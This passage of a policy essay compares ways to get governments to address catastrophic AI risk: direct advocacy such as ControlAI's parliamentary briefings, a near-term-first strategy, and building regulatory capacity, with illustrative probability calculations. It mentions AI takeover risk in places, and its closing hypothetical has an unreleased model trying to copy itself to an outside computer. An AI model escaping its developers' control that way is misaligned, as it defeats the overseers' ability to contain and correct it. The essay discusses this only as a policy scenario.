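An adviser who names catastrophic risk at the first meeting has no hidden aim that a partner or an official could discover later. The adviser also avoids the hardest step in the near-term-first strategy, which is widening a law written for near-term concerns to cover catastrophic risk. But the first step becomes harder, because officials have to take seriously a danger that may sound to them like science fiction.

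Several groups now raise catastrophic risk openly. MIRI, which welcomed the Obama White House's cautious report in 2016, has since turned mainly to public communication. ControlAI, a non-profit with fewer than 15 staff, briefs legislators about extinction risk and asks them to support its campaign publicly. The most detailed case for this approach is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank.

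### Why advocates want to name the danger first

Officials who hear only about bias and deepfakes will write rules about only those problems. CeSIA's head estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. That is a guess based on one person's meetings, but MIRI has noticed something similar in Washington. According to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, policymakers often think the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem. Work on deepfakes would not correct either mistake, because an official could enforce a deepfake law without learning whether any company can control a model more capable than its own engineers.

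CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, while 32 discussed biological risk, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned a takeover. Counting exact words misses submissions that describe the same fear in other words. CeSIA's head later accepted that about 7 per cent of the submissions raised some form of loss of control. Fewer than 1 per cent discussed extinction or anything comparable.

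Officials who adopt a measure without knowing the real reason for it may also give it up too easily. Suppose a privacy regulator can inspect every large AI model, and a company asks it to exempt models that handle no personal data. The regulator would have no privacy reason to refuse, although an adviser worried about loss of control might want those inspections more than any others. CeSIA's head calls such recommendations "brittle". This is a serious objection to the near-term-first strategy, because officials are unlikely to extend their work to a danger nobody has explained to them.

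Advocates of the direct approach also think there is too little time to proceed in stages. CeSIA's head believes a catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away, whereas narrow laws on earlier technologies often took more than twenty years to lead to wider ones. An accident could speed things up, but officials who have never heard of loss of control may treat it as an ordinary security problem. When Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding software flaws, CeSIA's head found that ministers' advisers became more interested in hacking, but their interest did not extend beyond it. The essay came out shortly before the public learned of the 2026 break-ins, which did bring loss of control into official letters and bills, so the essay's view of accidents was too pessimistic in at least some cases.

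Legislators may also be more receptive than people expect. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that some people advised ControlAI to work on "current issues" instead, and thinks ControlAI's results in Britain have proved them wrong.

### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that about half of the British legislators it briefed later supported its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by the forum writer lgonza and a co-author, compares the British campaign with eight others. Both writers declared a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) gives newer figures for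 Canada, where Ishual has done all the briefings alone.

| What ControlAI counted | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|
| British parliamentarians who signed its statement | 125 | May 2026 |
| Meetings with British parliamentarians | More than 160 | May 2026 |
| Legislators briefed in all countries | 279 | March 2026 |
| US congressional offices briefed | More than 90 | March 2026 |
| Canadian legislators briefed | More than 135 | November 2026 |
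| Canadian legislators who publicly support its statement | More than 40 | November 2026 |

The British statement is milder than ControlAI's aim of preventing superintelligence. It notes that leading scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. A Labour MP could sign it simply because they support the party's 2024 election promise. The sentence on extinction only reports what other people have said, so a signature does not prove that the signer fears extinction.

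ControlAI also proceeds in stages. According to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the group first tried to make parliamentarians aware of the problem and, as their understanding grew, moved on to the case for a ban. Unlike the near-term-first strategy, this approach raises catastrophic risk from the start.

By lgonza's calculation, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three people working on the British legislatures. Its total includes members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It gained about 35 MPs a year, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership that signed up 87 MPs in about a year. This is still impressive for a small group with an unfamiliar subject, since the People's Pledge had well-connected founders and the public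 already wanted a referendum.

The success rate of about one in two applies only to people who agreed to a meeting and did not already support the cause. Members who found the subject absurd presumably declined, so half of Parliament would not necessarily sign. CeSIA's head cites research in which serious ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing. ControlAI's results are hard to reconcile with this conclusion, unless legislators with no opinion on superintelligence are easier to persuade than voters with firm views, or signing the statement required little persuasion.

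Most of the legislators who signed are also not in government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings with the AI industry about AI policy, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI's supporters have nevertheless brought the subject into Parliament. The House of Lords debated it twice in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, to let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said the bill was not the right approach.

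In Canada, the briefings led to parliamentary hearings, but *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* notes that superintelligence "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa". In the United States, CeSIA's head counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, but only about three who push for safety even when doing so hurts them somewhat.

The figures show that many politicians were willing to listen in 2025 and 2026, but not that Moës was wrong to wait in 2020. ChatGPT and the 2023 extinction statement came in between, and ControlAI relies on the authority of the people who signed that statement. Some of the legislators might also have reached the same view without a briefing.

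Groups that take the direct approach may also struggle to find money. The Center for AI Policy, which promoted ambitious laws on catastrophic risk in Washington, has closed. It blamed its own hiring mistakes and funders who preferred research to advocacy.

### What an adviser may leave unsaid

Some people object that the near-term-first strategy is dishonest, but that depends on what the adviser does. Suppose an adviser asks a minister to let a privacy regulator inspect every large AI model, because inspections will protect people's data. If the adviser believes this and would support inspections for that reason alone, the argument is honest. The adviser may also hope, without saying so, that inspectors will one day look for signs of loss of control. But if the minister asks why the regulator should inspect models that handle no personal data, and the adviser invents a privacy reason, the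 adviser is misleading the minister.

Baum recommended giving people reasons they already care about, and published his case for doing so. Moës also recommended not discussing AGI in policy meetings for the time being. None of the people who proposed the strategy recommended misleading anyone about their aims.

Moës's defence was that Brussels was not ready to discuss AGI in 2020. This is a good reason to wait for a better moment, but a weaker one when an official has to face the consequences of a policy without being told all the reasons for it. A minister who lets the regulator inspect every model may have to fight the companies over it, and might not think privacy alone was worth the fight.

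Lobbyists routinely leave out reasons, and ministers expect it. But Moës wanted specialists to become trusted advisers, and people generally expect more candour from advisers they trust.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, has described making a similar choice. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he had originally defended open-source AI because he feared a few companies would become too powerful. In public he talked more about innovation and the spread of the technology, because those arguments made more sense to people at the time. He believed those public arguments too, but his readers did not know which reason mattered most to him.

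Failing to name specific risks can also make a document almost useless. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The submission named no specific risk, because its drafters feared that officials would dismiss all of it if they doubted one danger. An official who read it would have learned that some risks were unacceptable, but not which ones. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own version.

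There is little evidence that discovering an unstated aim destroys trust. The AI fellowships in Congress continued to grow after *Politico* revealed who was paying for them. ControlAI itself campaigned to ban deepfakes before it began its briefings on extinction. One critic of such regulation argued that heavily regulating AI because of deepfakes would obviously do more harm than good if not for catastrophic risk. The deepfake campaign evidently did not prevent ControlAI from winning supporters, though many of them may not have known about it.

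The two approaches are also closer in practice than the accusation suggests. CeSIA's head accepts that an adviser does not always have to be completely blunt at a first meeting, for example when a recommendation makes sense even to someone who does not understand catastrophic risk.

### The two approaches in numbers

A simple calculation can show which assumptions matter most in choosing between the two approaches. All the probabilities in it are illustrative.

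Suppose an adviser who starts with near-term concerns has a 0.8 chance of getting a hearing. The government then has a 0.6 chance of passing a suitable law, a 0.4 chance of widening its work to catastrophic risk, and a 0.5 chance of doing so in time. The overall chance of success is about 0.10. An advocate who raises catastrophic risk openly has only a 0.2 chance of a hearing and a 0.5 chance that it leads to a law. That law already covers catastrophic risk and, in this simple version, always arrives in time, so the overall chance is also 0.10.

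If the danger is closer, the chance of acting in time falls for both approaches, but it falls more for the near-term-first approach, which has more steps. In the table, the chance drops to 0.2 for that approach and 0.8 for the direct one.

| Assumptions | Near-term-first | Direct approach |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of widening rises to 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Less time | 0.04 | 0.08 |
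| Less time, with widening at 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

If the other starting numbers stay the same, near-term-first does better once the chance of widening exceeds about 0.42. People who disagree only about that chance can therefore reasonably choose different approaches. But someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years would need to be very confident about widening to prefer near-term-first.

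ControlAI's success rate of nearly one half describes individual legislators who accepted a meeting. In the calculation, a hearing means that a government takes the danger seriously enough to consider a law, which is much harder to achieve. Replacing the 0.2 with ControlAI's rate would therefore overstate the direct approach's chance of a hearing and raise the result to about 0.24.

The model counts a weak law and a strong one as equal successes. It leaves out the benefit of a bias law that protects job applicants but is never broadened, and the harm of a campaign that turns catastrophic risk into a partisan issue. It also leaves out the possibility that an accident could raise several of the probabilities at once.

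It also treats the approaches as alternatives, although different groups can pursue them at the same time. If their chances of success were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 0.19. They are not independent, because the same election or accident would affect both, and one group's warnings might make officials suspicious of the other. Even if that suspicion reduced the near-term-first group's chance of being heard from 0.8 to 0.6, the combined probability would still be about 0.16. The warnings might also help, since officials may find a quiet expert more reasonable after hearing from a blunt campaigner. CeSIA's head observes that established policy fields usually have both kinds of people.

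### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

A third option is for governments to build up their ability to regulate advanced AI while holding back on strict rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base this proposal on four assumptions:

- AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
- Nobody knows what form such AI will take or how best to govern it.
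- Its military importance will eventually force governments to oversee it.
- Governments will need years to build the institutions for this.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth taking for a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition. That may be true of money, but legislators' time is much harder to increase.

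They want developers to report sensitive safety information to the government and publish the rest. They estimate that Biden's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also want the law to protect employees who report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. The federal testing centre would get a permanent legal basis, more money and better-paid staff. Private experts could join a reserve corps for emergencies, and independent audits would come later.

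Winter and Bullock want regulators, not legislators, to decide which models the rules cover. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best reasoning models, apparently after spending less than $6 million on the base model's final training run. A regulator could have changed the threshold quickly, whereas California would have had to pass another bill.

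Like near-term-first, this approach emphasizes expertise and institutions, but it gives officials the real reason and focuses on the most capable models. It requires them to accept only that transformative AI is possible, which is less than ControlAI asks them to believe. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should support it anyway, since an international ban on developing the most capable AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. ControlAI would probably answer that the chance is low because so few politicians have heard the case for a ban.

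Critics of regulation worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock cannot rule this out, but most of their measures gather information, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They left out wider emergency powers because they thought the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government could abuse such powers.

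It has also become harder to build an expert staff that will last. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will. Someone must also decide when preparation is no longer enough. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. But legislators would have to agree on that event in advance, which would probably require discussing catastrophic risk openly.

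### Ball's warning about early rules

Ball is more cautious about regulation than Winter and Bullock, although he puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency". He wants to wait because early laws are hard to change, which is also why Moës and Brown wanted to help write the first ones.

Ball thinks legislators could easily choose the wrong problem, for instance by concentrating on AI that escapes control when the greater danger is a few companies with too much power. They might also regulate models above a threshold of computing power when it would be better to regulate companies, or create an agency that the AI industry comes to dominate. A law that made open-source AI harder to develop might strengthen the companies he fears.

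He opposed California's 2024 bill but supported SB 53 the following year, after the progress of reasoning models impressed him. He also thinks that some of the technical work needed to stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicide would help stop it from assisting with a biological weapon. This supports Baum's idea of co-benefits, but not the hope that a government working on one problem will move on to the other.

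CeSIA's head replies that the disagreement is mainly about the probability of catastrophe. If the chance of an AI takeover is 50 per cent, a law that cuts it by a tenth removes 5 percentage points of risk, which could justify a great deal of bad regulation. If the chance is 1 per cent, the same law removes only a tenth of a point. But this argument assumes that the law reduces the risk, which Ball doubts. If the law increased the risk instead, it would do more harm the more likely a catastrophe is.

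The EU AI Act provides some evidence for both sides. Its research exemption may now hinder the AI Office, as Ball would expect, but lawmakers have already amended other parts of the Act.

### What a government would do in the first year

People who talk openly about catastrophe differ on whether to begin with a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, would start by improving the government's understanding. He wants a small joint committee of Congress that could spend two years investigating AGI and could summon company heads. He also wants a register of advanced AI chips, so that the United States and China could later check whether each was keeping to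 an agreement.

| Approach | New rules in the first year | Other work in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term-first | A law on bias, privacy or children's chatbots, general enough to cover later systems | Hire technical staff for existing regulators and review their powers |
| Direct approach, ControlAI's version | A ban on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful models | Brief politicians and seek an international agreement |
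| Direct approach, Marsh's version | Few or none | Set up the committee, hire experts, register chips and prepare for talks with China |
| Radical optionality | Reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers | Fund model testing, improve security against theft and share information with allies |

Marsh's plan is closer to Winter and Bullock's than to ControlAI's, although he is much more worried about a takeover than Winter and Bullock are. Both plans call for hiring experts and gathering information before restricting development. They differ mainly over China, because Marsh wants the United States to prepare for a deal to slow AI down, while Winter and Bullock want to leave that choice open.

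Suppose that ten months into the year, a company discovers that an unreleased model has tried to copy itself to an outside computer. A privacy regulator might never hear about it, because the model had no customers and no personal data had leaked. Under Winter and Bullock's plan, the company would have to tell an office whose staff could understand the report, but the office might have no power to stop the company from continuing. A government following ControlAI's advice could stop the company if its ban had passed, but after ten months the legislature might well still be debating the ban.
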